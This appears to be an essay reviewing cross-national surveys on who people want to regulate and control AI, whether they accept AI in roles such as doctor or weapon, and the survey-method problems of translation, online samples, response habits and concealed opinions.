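People's trust in their own country to regulate AI is a poor guide to whether they prefer government or firms. South Africans were more likely than Britons or Americans to trust their country to regulate AI, but if anything they leaned toward firms, while Britons and Americans chose government. Researchers therefore shouldn't use trust as a substitute for preference, or the reverse, although six countries and different samples in the two surveys are not enough to establish that the two are unrelated.

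China has by far the strongest preference for government, which seems to support the authority hypothesis. But when Chinese respondents had to choose between a proposal from government and one from firms, they chose the one from firms about four times in ten.

The answers also depended on what the AI would be used for. Overall, respondents had no clear preference between government and firms for AI in the workplace, but they favoured government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for warfare. Brazil's preference for firms and South Africa's similar leaning appeared only in the workplace questions. International rules were most popular for warfare, where they led by 5 points. The question "Who should control AI?" may therefore be too broad, since the same person might want a company to decide how software schedules shifts and a treaty to govern attack drones.

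One limit is that Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should develop the regulation, which is only one kind of power over AI. They didn't ask who should own AI systems, inspect them or switch them off, and respondents couldn't choose to delegate the decisions to an AI.

### Which people prefer what

Before the experiment, respondents said how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. On a seven-point scale, average agreement ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Within countries, older, richer and better-educated people agreed more, as did people who saw AI as a risk or knew more about it. Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted agreement.

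Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with more confidence in their national government had a stronger preference for government over firms as the regulator of AI. People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference, though they still slightly favoured government. Trust in government therefore seems to have some effect on who people want to write the rules, but little effect on whether they want rules.

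This comparison calls for caution. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned it in advance, and they looked at several such splits, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also asked about confidence in government after the experiment, so someone who had just chosen government over firms several times might have reported more confidence in government to be consistent.

The result on ideology also concerns only economic views. The survey measured ideology with three questions: whether incomes should be more equal, whether the state should own industry, and whether governments or individuals should provide for people. A socialist and a free-marketeer can be equally deferential to authority, so a weak link with economic ideology is not evidence against the authority hypothesis.

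No question in the survey tests that hypothesis directly. The full questionnaire includes items on confidence in institutions, trust in other people, national sovereignty and satisfaction with the political system, but none on obedience, respect for authority, strong leaders or how to raise children.

### Explaining the differences between countries

Lundgren and Tallberg published their main hypotheses before analysing the data, and the results supported several of them. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, more strongly preferred safety. People who favoured international cooperation even at some cost to national sovereignty more strongly preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also expected left-leaning respondents to favour government over firms more strongly, but found only a modest difference.

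All of these hypotheses are about individuals. The explanations that Lundgren and Tallberg give for differences between countries are conjectures, which they support by pointing to research on other subjects:

- Chinese and Indian respondents care less about safety because people there want growth from technology, in economies that have large AI sectors and are still developing.
- Brazilians and South Africans are more open to rules from firms because people look for alternatives where the state is less well equipped to govern complex technology.
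- Chinese and American respondents are less keen on international rules because their countries lead in AI and have more to lose from sharing control.

Each explanation is plausible, but each accounts for only two of the seven countries and finds little support in the other five. If weak states drive people toward firms, India should favour firms too, since it is poorer than Brazil or South Africa, but it leans slightly toward government. The explanation also does not easily explain why Brazilians and South Africans favoured firms only in the workplace questions, although a defender could reply that firms are hardly an alternative to the state in policing and war.

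The same survey points to an alternative to the third conjecture. Brazilian and Indian respondents were relatively keen on international cooperation in general, while Americans were more divided, so Americans' indifference to international AI rules might reflect their views on cooperation and have little to do with their country's lead in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg could check this by comparing Americans with equally internationalist people elsewhere, but they don't report such a comparison.

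The authority hypothesis would be another such conjecture. It fits China's preference for government about as well as the other explanations fit the pairs of countries they address, and these data give no reason to prefer it.

### Does matching public opinion make regulation legitimate?

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the most popular form of AI regulation prioritized safety, was run by governments and applied internationally. The least popular prioritized innovation, was run by firms and applied nationally. Because they expect people to comply more readily with rules that match public preferences, Lundgren and Tallberg advise governments that want lasting support to put more weight on safety, strengthen public oversight and invest in international coordination.

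The claim about compliance relies on earlier research, since this survey didn't ask whether people would obey or resist any of the proposals. The claim also concerns what people will accept, which is a separate question from whether a government has the right to impose a rule. Public opinion settles the question of right only if the opinions deserve some weight.

One objection is that many people don't know enough about AI for their preferences to count for much. Only 23% of respondents answered all three of the survey's factual questions correctly. The questions asked them to pick out an AI application, an AI company and a feared consequence of AI from short lists. The wrong answers to the first included an electric pencil sharpener. Informed and uninformed respondents had similar preferences for safety, so the objection matters little there. It matters more for the choice of rule-maker,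 because people who knew more favoured government more strongly.

Preferences about the rule-maker also changed during the survey. Compared with the first set of questions, government's lead over firms was 4 points larger in the second set and 3 points larger in the third. The overall lead was only about 3 points, so respondents must have started with almost no preference between the two. Some may have been working out a view, and others may have been getting tired. Either way, a preference that takes a few minutes to appear is weak evidence of lasting resistance to rules written by firms. The preference for safety stayed much the same throughout.

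A defender of the argument can answer that people vote and protest on the opinions they have, even badly informed ones, so a government that ignores those opinions may lose public support. This is a good answer if the aim is regulation that lasts, but it gives no reason to think the public's choice is wise or fair.

The other objection is that a government may have shaped the preferences it then satisfies. Lundgren and Tallberg write that China's approach matches public preferences on government control but departs from them on the level at which AI is regulated. That is true of the average across seven countries, but their Chinese respondents preferred national rules, so China's approach matches its own public on both points. If matching preferences is enough for legitimacy, a state with enough control over schools and news could make its policy legitimate by first teaching people to want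 it. The survey can't show whether this has happened. Chinese respondents may have absorbed the official view, arrived at it independently, or judged it the safe answer to give. Official influence is a less likely explanation for the American preference for safety, since Americans favoured it by 17 points while their government was emphasising innovation.

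## Asking whether AI should make the decisions

Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents who should write the rules for AI, but not whether an AI should make decisions itself. Researchers who have asked about this get very different answers, from three-quarters of people welcoming an AI to a strong majority preferring a human. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Researchers have to name a job for the AI, which implies how much could go wrong, and they may also mention who would do the job otherwise.

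### Letting AI fill a role

The widest comparison, *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), analyses the answers of 30,994 adults in 35 countries to a survey by Ithra, a Saudi cultural centre, and the consultancy PSB Insights. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements about what they would do. The table gives the share who agreed somewhat or strongly.

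| Role | What the respondent would do | Average of countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Use a service such as a chatbot to talk through a minor mental health challenge | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher | Let an AI schoolteacher teach their child | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
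| Doctor | Let an AI doctor diagnose them | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

In every country, at least half of respondents accepted the companion and at least a quarter accepted the doctor. Acceptance varied across countries by 38 points for the companion and more than 50 for the teacher.

Yankouskaya and colleagues interpret the averages as a hierarchy of roles, but the statements also differ in how much is at stake. The companion helps with daily tasks, so it is more an assistant than a friend, and the mental health statement describes a minor challenge. In the statements' wording, respondents would "use" AI for both, but "let" it teach or diagnose. Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguish using AI from giving up authority to it, and by that standard the two most popular statements mainly measure acceptance of AI.

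The order can change when people are asked about different tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, gave 289 American adults who had used AI one scenario from each of nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than mental health tasks, which included supporting people in emotional distress. The contrast with the 35-country survey may come partly from the sample, but talking through a minor problem is also much easier to entrust to a chatbot than supporting someone in distress.

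Countries could differ in willingness because different kinds of people live in them, so Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. In effect, they compared men with average scores on the other five traits. The most and least willing countries were still nearly 30 percentage points apart, and the adjustment removed only about 28% of the variance (a measure of spread) between countries.

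They take the remaining gap as a sign that national context itself matters. But their model leaves out age, education, income, respect for authority and trust in institutions, so attitudes toward authority are only one of many possible explanations. Another is a tendency to agree with any statement, which would look like support for AI in every role because all four statements favour AI.

The survey is also old for this subject, since Ithra collected the answers in July and August 2023, within nine months of ChatGPT's release. It covered only internet users, who can differ considerably from the rest of the population in countries where many people are offline. Some of the gaps between countries may therefore reflect differences in who is online.

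Newer figures come from slightly different questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) covers 29 countries from the International Social Survey Programme's 2024 round. Across these countries, 57% of adults were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with both, while people in the Philippines were the most concerned. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) covers 37 countries and reports more optimism than concern about AI, but this measures acceptance, so it can't update the 2023 figures on delegation.

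Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The gaps between the most and least willing countries can still be large. Suppose that 35% of people in one country and 65% in another of equal size would accept an AI doctor. The gap is 30 percentage points, but country accounts for only 9% of the variance in individual answers, because many people in both countries say yes and many say no.

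### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

None of the four statements in the 35-country survey mentions a human alternative. Someone who would let an AI diagnose them may be comparing that with seeing a good doctor today or with waiting a long time for any doctor. Even Marta, the invented nurse who wants the senior doctor to allocate the last intensive-care bed, might accept the software's choice if no senior doctor were on duty that night.

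In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples from six countries whether a person or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions. Most of the decisions involved a serious risk. Some respondents received no further information, while others read a brief account of the person's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both.

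In all six countries, a strong majority preferred the human. Information changed the size of that majority:

- Reading about the human's expertise increased it by 3 percentage points.
- Reading about the algorithm's data reduced it by 11 points.
- Reading about both reduced it by 8 points.

If 70% had chosen the human without any information, for example, the three figures would be 73%, 59% and 62%, so most people would still choose the human in every case. People probably assume that a human decision-maker has some expertise, so being told about it adds little, whereas many don't know what an algorithm bases its decisions on. The two effects also add up almost exactly (3 minus 11 is minus 8), so praise for the human did not noticeably reduce the effect of praise for the algorithm.

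People's experience with algorithms also mattered. Among those who had had good experiences, information about the algorithm's data reversed the usual preference for humans. Kaiser and colleagues still conclude that information alone has a fairly modest effect.

*In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found people about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings. The serious risks in the six-country study may have made people more likely to choose humans, though the two studies also used different samples.

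People may also prefer humans because they expect them to do the job better. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* controlled for this expectation by showing American respondents how well each decision-maker performed and giving humans and algorithms equally good records on average. Respondents still favored the human by 7.6 percentage points in a scenario about crime and 4.3 points in one about loans, which means they chose the human about 54% and 52% of the time. These majorities are slim compared with those in the six-country study. Much of the resistance to algorithms may therefore be doubt about their competence, which better performance could overcome, though a small part seems to be a preference for humans as such.

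### Algorithms in government

When a government makes the decision, the people affected usually can't switch to another provider. In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) surveyed 17,000 people in 16 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. On average, respondents supported 4.44 of the eight reasons they were given for a government to use algorithms, and 55.6% supported more than half.

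Opinion was divided in every country, with the share who supported most of the reasons ranging from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. It fell below half in only four countries. Age, education, gender and income explained most of the variation between countries. Yankouskaya and colleagues' adjustment explained much less, perhaps because it left out three of these characteristics, or because their 35 countries differ more from one another than OECD members do.

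The reasons offered affected who approved. People on the right tended to favour reasons about efficiency, such as making better use of public money, while reasons about fairness, such as keeping officials' biases out of decisions, appealed more to the left. A survey that offered only one kind of reason could therefore make algorithmic government look like a left-wing or a right-wing cause. People may also accept a reason without supporting the policy. For example, someone may agree that an algorithm would save money and still not want it to decide who receives a disability benefit.

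The kind of decision matters at least as much. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2019 European survey in which most people let a computer correct spelling on its own, but only 6% would let it preselect job candidates. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found a similar pattern within government. It analyzed responses from 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan, surveyed in November 2024, who rated their support from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Average support for AI in simple, routine administrative tasks was 2.72 in Britain and 3.08 in Japan. For complex tasks, it fell to 2.23 and 2.75.

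People in both countries preferred to limit AI to simple work, but the Japanese were more supportive of both uses. British support was below the middle of the scale even for routine tasks. Few Japanese people want greater respect for authority, so their higher support for AI fits poorly with a simple version of the authority hypothesis, although this compares only two countries.

### Weapons that act without a human decision

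*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey on military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were on a scale from 1 to 7. One was a defence system that automatically finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated how far they agreed, on another seven-point scale, that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. The table shows the averages, and 4 is the midpoint of both scales.

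| Country | Machines should never decide over life and death without human control | Fully autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

In every country, people rated the autonomous system the least acceptable of the six uses and agreed strongly with the principle of human control. But how much they disliked removing human control varied by country. In Britain, people rated the autonomous system 0.8 points lower than AI that identifies targets for air strikes, while in Taiwan the difference was only 0.3 points.

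The two columns seem to contradict each other. Most publics firmly reject machines that decide over life and death, yet everywhere except Britain the average rating for a machine that does so is above the midpoint. The wording probably explains part of the difference. The statement of principle brings to mind a machine choosing its victims, while the other item describes a defence system that destroys "enemy units". Jungherr and colleagues point out that the debate over autonomous weapons centres on offensive ones. Some respondents may also have assumed that a commander who switches the system on still controls it.

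Many people had no opinion on the weapon. In France, 904 respondents answered the question about the principle, but only 674 rated the autonomous system. The average for the system therefore leaves out about a third of the French sample, many of whom presumably agree with the principle but can't tell how it applies to a particular weapon.

### Wanting AI to act and the state to control it

People in China support both delegating decisions to AI and strict state control of it. Chinese respondents rated the autonomous weapon higher than respondents in any other country except Taiwan did. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents also preferred most strongly that government rather than firms make the rules, and agreed most that AI requires regulation. Their tendency to give high ratings may have inflated their approval of the weapon, but not their preference for government over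 firms.

These answers are consistent because an army that deploys an autonomous weapon belongs to the state, so approving of the weapon doesn't take power away from the government. A deferential person could easily give both answers.

Control can also make delegation acceptable. Passengers let an autopilot fly them across an ocean partly because a public authority inspects the aircraft and licenses the pilots. Many people want similar safeguards for AI. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were often happy for an AI to do most of a task as long as a person supervised it or had the final say. Pasquini (2026) finds in *Americans Open to AI in Healthcare but Want Human Oversight* that Americans are open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but generally only with human review. In *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, heart patients in Germany, the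 Netherlands and Britain welcomed models that predict their personal risk, but few wanted to leave medical decisions to an algorithm. These findings concern human reviewers rather than state regulators, but people who want human review may well want a regulator to ensure that it happens.

Two views can each have majority support in a country even if most people don't hold both. Suppose that 60% of a population would let AI diagnose patients and 60% want strict state control of AI. The people who hold both views could be as few as 20% of the population or as many as 60%. In the first case, most supporters of AI doctors don't want strict control, and in the second, all of them do. The national percentages are the same in both cases, so researchers can only distinguish them by asking the same people both questions.

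## Translating the questions and collecting honest answers

Asking the same people about authority and AI helps only if respondents in Osaka and Munich are answering the same questions and feel free to answer truthfully. Most international surveys start from a *source questionnaire*, usually in English, which teams in each country translate and put to a sample of the population. Mistakes at any stage can look like differences in attitude.

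### Checking a translation

The traditional way to check a translation is *back-translation*. One translator puts the English questionnaire into Polish, for example, and another puts the Polish back into English without seeing the original. The researchers then compare the two English texts. Much of the method's appeal is that they don't need to know Polish, but this also means they never assess the text that respondents will read.

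In *team translation*, several translators work separately and then go through their versions with a reviewer, and an adjudicator decides when the text is ready. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines add a trial with respondents and a written record of the decisions, and call the whole sequence TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation).

Schoua-Glusberg and Villar (2013), in *Backtranslation vs. Committee Approach*, compared the two methods on 66 statements about coping with stress. Three translators each put the statements into Polish and then agreed on a joint version. The researchers also gave the draft by the best-qualified translator to a back-translator. When they compared the resulting English with the original, 31 statements matched in meaning and 35 seemed not to:

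- 12 had a problem in the Polish.
- 12 had a problem that the back-translator had introduced.
- 5 turned out to be fine.
- 6 needed more investigation, because of idioms or ambiguous English.

Back-translation therefore raised at least as many false alarms as real ones. The team seems to have caught every problem that back-translation caught, as well as ten statements whose Polish had the right meaning but sounded stilted. *Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) likewise found that the method uncovers some problems but raises quite a few false alarms.

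The Polish experiment was small, and its results were preliminary. The team also had the advantage of three translators working on every statement. When 12 Polish speakers compared the wordings, they split evenly over which sounded more natural, so the team's improvements in style may matter less to respondents than to translators, and a clumsy sentence can get the same answers as an elegant one.

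Back-translation is still useful when the people in charge can't read the target language. *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, by cApStAn, a company that checks translations, suggests that reviewers use it to show the questionnaire's authors where a problem lies. Schoua-Glusberg and Villar recommend something similar for teams whose adjudicator doesn't speak the language.

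### "Authority", "control", "oversight" and "regulate"

The most important words for the authority hypothesis are hard to translate because each has several meanings in English. "Authority" can mean the standing that makes people defer to someone, the right to give orders, or a public body such as a tax authority. German uses *Autorität* for the standing and *Behörde* for the public body. Japanese uses *ken'i* for standing or prestige, *kenryoku* for power over others, and *tōkyoku* for the authorities, meaning officials. A Japanese respondent could easily approve of *ken'i* but dislike *kenryoku*.

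Japanese respondents expect the "government" to provide security but dislike "authority", according to the World Values Survey's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021). The dislike already appeared in an earlier round, IHSN's *World Values Survey 2010, Wave 6* (2021), where 2,383 Japanese respondents averaged 2.73 on whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing (1) or a bad thing (3). But this consistency doesn't show that the translation is sound, because surveys that track change usually keep their wording, and a word with bad connotations would put people off every time.

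"Control" is easy to mistranslate into French because *contrôler* often means to check or inspect. The *contrôleur* on a French train, for example, checks tickets. If "Who should control AI?" is translated with *contrôler*, respondents could take it to mean who should inspect AI. Back-translation would probably miss this, since the obvious English translation of *contrôler* is "control", which matches the original.

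The word "oversight" adds to the translation problem. The European Union's AI Act requires "human oversight" of risky systems, which its German version calls *menschliche Aufsicht* and its French version *contrôle humain*. A French questionnaire that asked about both control and oversight would need another word for one of them, and *surveillance*, an obvious candidate, can suggest spying.

Poushter and colleagues report how much people trust countries "to regulate" the use of AI. French has two verbs for this: *réglementer*, which means to lay down rules, and *réguler*, which is closer to keeping something in balance. People may associate *réglementer* with the state and find it easier to imagine companies doing what *réguler* describes. A translator's choice of verb could therefore change answers about who should regulate AI, even among people with the same views on AI.

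Survey designers try to prevent such accidents with notes for translators. The International Social Survey Programme's *Digital Societies I* (2023), the source questionnaire for its 2024 round, shows how hard this is. One question asks who should be mostly responsible for protecting personal information online: companies, people themselves or public authorities. The note says that translators might use "government" for "public authorities". The next question asks whether the government should have the right to film people in public and monitor their emails, but its note defines "government" as public authorities primarily involved in law enforcement.

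Respondents don't see the notes. In a country whose translators take the suggestion, people read the same word for the body that protects their data and the one that reads their emails, while people elsewhere read two different words. If that country then shows less enthusiasm for public protection of data, the shared word might be the reason.

A question about AI can avoid much of this by naming an action instead of using an abstract noun. "Who should decide which AI systems companies may sell?" is longer than "Who should control AI?", but a translator has fewer ways to get it wrong.

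### What Gallup learned from 48 interviews

Even a faultless translation can fail if people don't share the designers' idea of AI. The polling company Gallup partnered with Microsoft to add questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Before settling the wording, it held *cognitive interviews*, in which interviewers ask people how they understood a question and arrived at an answer. The 48 participants lived in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and some had never used AI. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe what went wrong.

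When asked what AI meant to them, participants generally talked about chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use for predictions. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". When people with this idea of AI say the government should control it, they may be thinking about what a chatbot is allowed to say, while the researcher is thinking about police cameras or weapons.

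Gallup tried an abstract definition of AI as something that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but it confused people more than it helped. The final version lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know.

The ISSP questionnaire uses the kind of definition that failed, describing AI as the ability of a robot or computer to "perform tasks commonly associated with humans". This probably does little harm to its questions on driverless cars and robot surgeons, because they describe the situation, but it would do more harm to a general question about who should control AI.

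Gallup's solution also has drawbacks. Its definition lists only things that chatbots and similar tools do, which matches what people already had in mind but steers them away from the systems that governments use on citizens. Naming different tools in each country may also affect the answers, because respondents shown a domestic product might be more willing to trust their government with it than respondents shown a foreign one. Lau and Nugroho say that Gallup will examine whether the definition produces comparable answers.

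Another draft question asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants had plenty to say but wouldn't choose between the two. An Indian woman was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant wasn't worried personally but feared for people early in their careers. Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

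People might also resist a question that offers only government or companies as the controller of AI, since many might want officials to write the rules and companies to do the testing. Separate questions would let them say so but wouldn't show which they prefer, so a good survey of oversight probably needs both kinds of question.

Gallup also decided to ask first whether people have heard of AI, and to skip the questions on use and attitudes for those who haven't. People who have heard of AI but don't use it still get the attitude questions, because many of them gave reasoned answers in the interviews. Filtering out people who haven't heard of AI would have removed many of the Indian answers in Pew's survey. The remaining answers would mean more, but they would come only from the better-informed part of India's population, whereas in a country where everyone has heard of AI, they would come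 from the whole population.

Forty-eight people are enough to reveal a confusion but too few to show how common it is. None of the four countries is in East Asia or the Middle East. Lau and Nugroho give no results from the World Poll itself, which was still being conducted when they wrote.

### Who is missing from online panels

Many surveys about AI are done online, which is cheap. Ipsos (2025) surveyed people in a range of countries about AI, using its own online panels, its partners' panels and *river sampling*, which recruits people through links on websites they are visiting. In the United States, it used its KnowledgePanel, which is probability-based, meaning that Ipsos invites people at random.

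For the next edition, Ipsos (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points either way in the United States and 3.8 points in each of the other countries, or 5.3 after an adjustment for weighting. These margins cover only random sampling error among people a survey could have reached. They don't account for people it couldn't reach, such as farmers who never go online. The share of such people may vary widely between countries, so samples with similar margins may not represent their populations equally well.

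In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) set quotas to make their online sample in China resemble the country's internet users. The sample still came out younger and more educated, which they describe as typical of online surveys there.

An online panel with too many graduates can make minority support for state control of AI look like majority support. In a hypothetical country, graduates make up 30% of adults, and 60% of them want the government to license AI systems, compared with 40% of everyone else. True support is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46%. If graduates make up 80% of the panel, measured support is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56%.

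Researchers usually respond by *weighting*, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. This gives the correct estimate of 46% if the panel's non-graduates think like non-graduates elsewhere. But the non-graduates who join online panels may be mostly city people who are comfortable with technology. If 50% of them want licensing, the weighted estimate is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53%, which still wrongly shows majority support.

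Real panels may err in the same direction, since better-educated respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey were keener on regulating AI. A panel with too many educated people could overstate support for regulation, especially where the panel differs most from the population. Where face-to-face interviews are too expensive, researchers can at least compare educated city dwellers across countries and limit their conclusions to that group.

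### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use a scale. Some tend to agree with whatever statement they read (*acquiescence*), and others favour the ends of the scale (*extreme responding*). If these habits are more common in one country than another, the countries' average scores will differ even where people hold the same opinions.

*Balanced items*, like those in Altemeyer's authoritarianism scale, correct for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a statement says. Agreeing indicates more authoritarianism on half the items and less on the other half. Suppose people in two countries hold identical views, but acquiescence adds half a point to every answer in country B, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Once the reversed items are reverse-scored, the added half points cancel out and the two countries get the same average.

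| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| The government should approve AI systems before release | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Companies should be free to release AI systems without approval | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| The answer on companies, reversed (6 minus the answer) | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average of the government answer and the reversed answer | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Country B would look half a point keener on state control if the survey used only the statement about government, but the difference disappears when it uses both statements. ISSP's questions on technology in general only partly correct for this habit of agreeing, because two of the three statements are positive about technology and the third is that it does more harm than good. A half-point tendency to agree would therefore still raise the average pro-technology score by about 0.17. Gallup's separate yes/no questions about feelings face a related risk, since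 someone inclined to say yes can report being happy, sad and worried at the same time.

Balancing doesn't help with extreme responding. Suppose that in two countries 70% of people favour government approval and 30% oppose it. If people in one country answer 4 or 2, the average is 3.4. If people in the other answer 5 or 1, it is 3.8. Reversing the statement would produce the same gap.

*Anchoring vignettes* can deal with both habits. Respondents rate a few short descriptions on the same scale that they use for their own view, which shows what they mean by the numbers. In a survey on AI, they might say how much state control each of these arrangements involves, from 1 (none) to 7 (complete):

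- Registration: companies must tell a ministry about each AI system but need no permission.
- Licensing: a ministry tests each system and can forbid it.

Lena and Omar, two invented respondents, both answer 5 when asked how much control the state should have. Lena gave registration a 2 and licensing a 4, so she wants more control than licensing involves. Omar gave registration a 4 and licensing a 6, so he wants something between the two. An analyst can replace their raw answers with a position relative to the vignettes:

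1. below registration
2. level with registration
3. between registration and licensing
4. level with licensing
5. above licensing

Lena now scores 5 and Omar 3, although their original answers were the same.

The correction assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves, and that they all picture the same arrangement when they read each vignette. The second assumption is doubtful for questions about the state. Licensing may seem strict to someone whose government enforces every rule, but a formality to someone who can get a licence by bribing an official. Their ratings would then reflect a real difference between their governments, and the correction would wrongly remove that difference.

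Forced choices like those in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment avoid these habits altogether, because they involve no scale.

### When people hide their views

People who live under an authoritarian government may think it unwise to tell a stranger that they distrust it. A *list experiment* lets them answer honestly without revealing their individual views. Researchers split a sample at random and give both halves a list of harmless items, but one half's list also includes the sensitive item. Everyone says how many items they agree with, not which ones. The difference between the two averages is the share who agree with the sensitive item.

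*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Russia in January 2015. Respondents who saw a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average. Those who saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference is 0.81, so the estimate of Putin's support was 81%, only about five points below the share who said they supported him when asked directly.

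In China, researchers have generally found larger gaps. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) used a 2015 national survey that asked people how many groups on a list they trusted. The list included doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and for half the sample it also included county or district officials. They compared the result with answers to a direct question in a different national survey from a year earlier. Nicholson and Huang asked the same 1,602 people both kinds of question online in 2018, shortly after China removed the limit on presidential terms.

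| What people trusted or supported | Asked directly | By list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| County or district officials (Li and colleagues) | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14.4 |
| Local government (Nicholson and Huang) | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Central government (Nicholson and Huang) | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Removing the presidential term limit (Nicholson and Huang) | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |

The term-limit figures exclude people who gave a neutral answer when asked directly. Even in the list experiment, most of Nicholson and Huang's respondents trusted the central government.

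Earlier results for the central government or national leaders vary widely. Nicholson and Huang cite a gap of 4 points from face-to-face interviews in 2012–13 and gaps of 25 and 28 points from two online surveys. An early version of the study with the 25-point gap, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, reported gaps of 16 to 22 points on four measures of support for the regime.

Some of this variation may come from the comparisons. Li and colleagues asked the direct question on a scale from 0 to 10 and counted answers of 6 or more as trust. Someone who answers 6 might not include county officials when counting the groups they trust, so part of the 14-point gap could come from the scale.

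The more serious dispute is over the method. Because counting is tedious, people may undercount more when a list is longer, which would lower the estimate for any added item. Frye and colleagues tested this with figures Russians had no reason to fear criticising. In March 2021, 56% of Russians said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, but the list estimate was 34%. For the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, support was 61% when people were asked directly and 39% with the list. The gap for Putin that June was similar, with 69% support when people were asked directly and 46% to 48% with the lists. Since Russians are unlikely to pretend to support Castro, Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some concealment.

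Undercounting on that scale could produce most of the Chinese gaps. It may not explain all of them, because Nicholson and Huang's lists for central and local government were the same length and differed in only one item, yet the gap was larger for central government. This is weak evidence, though, because the estimates are rough. The margin of error for the local government estimate of 67% extends below 50%.

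Researchers also disagree about why people would overstate their trust. In *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?*, Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018) found in experiments that Chinese adults' good feelings about the state carried over into their evaluations of television, which they take as evidence against fear as the explanation. Nicholson and Huang think fear is the main cause but manners matter too. In their survey, people who generally adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did.

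Nicholson and Huang point out that Chinese social norms call for deference to authority. If deferential people are more likely to give answers that flatter the state, they will also be more likely to tell an interviewer that the state should control AI, whatever they think in private. Authority attitudes would then correlate with stated oversight preferences, as the authority hypothesis predicts, even if deference had no effect on who people actually want to control AI.

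Li and colleagues show that hidden views can create such a link. When asked directly, people with health insurance reported more trust in county officials than people without it, which suggests that welfare programmes win trust. In the list experiment, the link vanished. Li and colleagues warn that researchers can't tell in advance whether concealment will exaggerate or mask a relationship, because studies disagree about which people conceal most. One pattern in the research they review is that better-educated and richer people seldom refuse sensitive questions but more often give false answers, while poorer people more often decline to answer. An online panel of educated city dwellers may therefore have few missing answers but many insincere ones.

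A question on state control of AI is probably less sensitive than one on the president's term, since a person can favour another regulator without criticising anyone. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also made it somewhat safer to answer honestly, because Chinese respondents who picked a proposal with rules written by firms could say they chose it for its other features. Their finding that Chinese respondents preferred government is therefore somewhat more credible than if they had asked directly, though cautious respondents could still have picked the government's proposal each time.

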